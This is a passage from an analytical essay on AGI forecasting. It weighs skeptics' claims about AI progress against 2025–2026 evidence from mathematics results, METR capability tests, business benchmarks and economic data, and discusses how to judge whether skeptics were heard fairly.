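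Wiblin had written in July that the renaissance in AI mathematics he once expected had not happened. Believers in AI capabilities, including the worried group in FRI's 2023 debate, had underestimated AI in mathematics too.

Some skeptics will reply that they only doubted the methods of the time, and that today's systems add reinforcement learning and other techniques to the language models of 2022. That is a fair point if they said in advance which methods they meant. Otherwise, no success could refute them, because they could attribute it to whatever was new. The more specific claim that language models need a separate reasoning program to do original mathematics has already failed. Wiblin reports that in May 2026 an ordinary OpenAI language model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry without using any mathematical software.

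### What skeptics can still point to

AI remains much weaker at tasks where nobody can quickly check whether it has succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks matter for automating research, which requires deciding what is worth trying.

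Running a business is harder still. Wiblin describes an AI-managed café in Stockholm that spent all but $2,000 of its initial $18,000 in two months and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, though many cafés run by people fail too. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that imitates a month of office work, the best model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks. These results date from mid-2026, so newer models may do better. Wiblin thinks AI is improving at such work but knows of no test that shows whether the gap between its performance on this work and on tidier tasks is narrowing.

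*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also found forecasts too high when it compared them with the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and those based on the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times too high for both. Part of the gap may arise because METR timed people who had never seen the code before. Wiblin thinks employees who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, but even a tenfold correction would leave the METR-based estimates three or four times too high.

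The wider economy has also changed less than AI has. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). This fits the claim that economic effects lag behind capability, although the unemployment rate may not count people whom companies never hired. Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year by May, which counts against the strongest version of that claim, and Wiblin thinks the argument that AI is useless is dead.

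Some early dates for AGI have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 has little time left to come true. But these dates came from AI developers, and the alignment field did not simply accept them. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance. Kokotajlo, one of the field's best-known believers in short timelines, has never recorded a median forecast earlier than 2027.

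### Which claims have failed

| Skeptical claim | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress has stopped, or AI is useless | Refuted | Longer time horizons, rapidly growing revenue |
| AI will not reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad for many years | Refuted | It did so in July 2025 |
| Language models cannot solve important open problems | Refuted | Proofs of famous conjectures |
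| Useful coding agents need continual learning first | Refuted | Agents became useful without it |
| Longer tasks will make AI as expensive as people | Weakened | AI cost about 3% as much on METR's tasks |
| Skill at checkable tasks will not carry over to messy work | Unresolved, with some support | Weak results in judgement and business |
| Economic effects will lag far behind capability | Unresolved, with some support | Low unemployment, but very fast revenue growth |
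| Current methods lack something that AGI needs | Unresolved | No agreed test |
| AGI is decades away | Unresolved | No AGI yet, but much shorter forecasts |

The refuted claims all set a limit that AI could visibly pass. Of the unresolved claims, the one that AGI is decades away is the easiest to refute and would take the longest to confirm. If AGI arrived in 2028, the claim would clearly be false, but a skeptic who expects AGI in 2060 can't be proved right for more than 30 years. Until then, skeptics' failed forecasts will accumulate faster than their successful ones, even if they are right about the date.

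### Why accuracy does not show who was heard fairly

Whether a skeptic got a fair hearing depends on what people knew at the time and how they used it, so a skeptic can be wrong and still have been treated badly. An editor who rejects an essay unread because its author is unknown has been unfair, even if events later refute the essay. A judge can also reject a weak argument fairly, after careful study and for good reasons, and later see its conclusion come true.

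A skeptic's criticism of a forecast or survey can be correct whatever happens with AI. The *AI 2027* team fixed the bug that titotal found in its model in 2025, but by November 2026 the team was predicting dramatic events in 2027. Even if those events happen, the team will have been right to fix the bug. If AGI arrives in 2028, Bouchard's estimate that this had almost no chance will look terrible, but Bouchard will still have been right about how FRI misdescribed its survey.

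A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probabilistic forecast. Someone who gives five unrelated events a 20% chance each should expect one to happen on average. Critics who quote only the forecast for that event will make a well-calibrated skeptic look foolish.

A long record of skeptics' predictions would be more informative. If a community had rejected 50 specific predictions by skeptics and 40 had come true, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the community was not listening to them. Nobody has compiled such a record for the alignment field, and many skeptics have never given forecasts precise enough to include in one.
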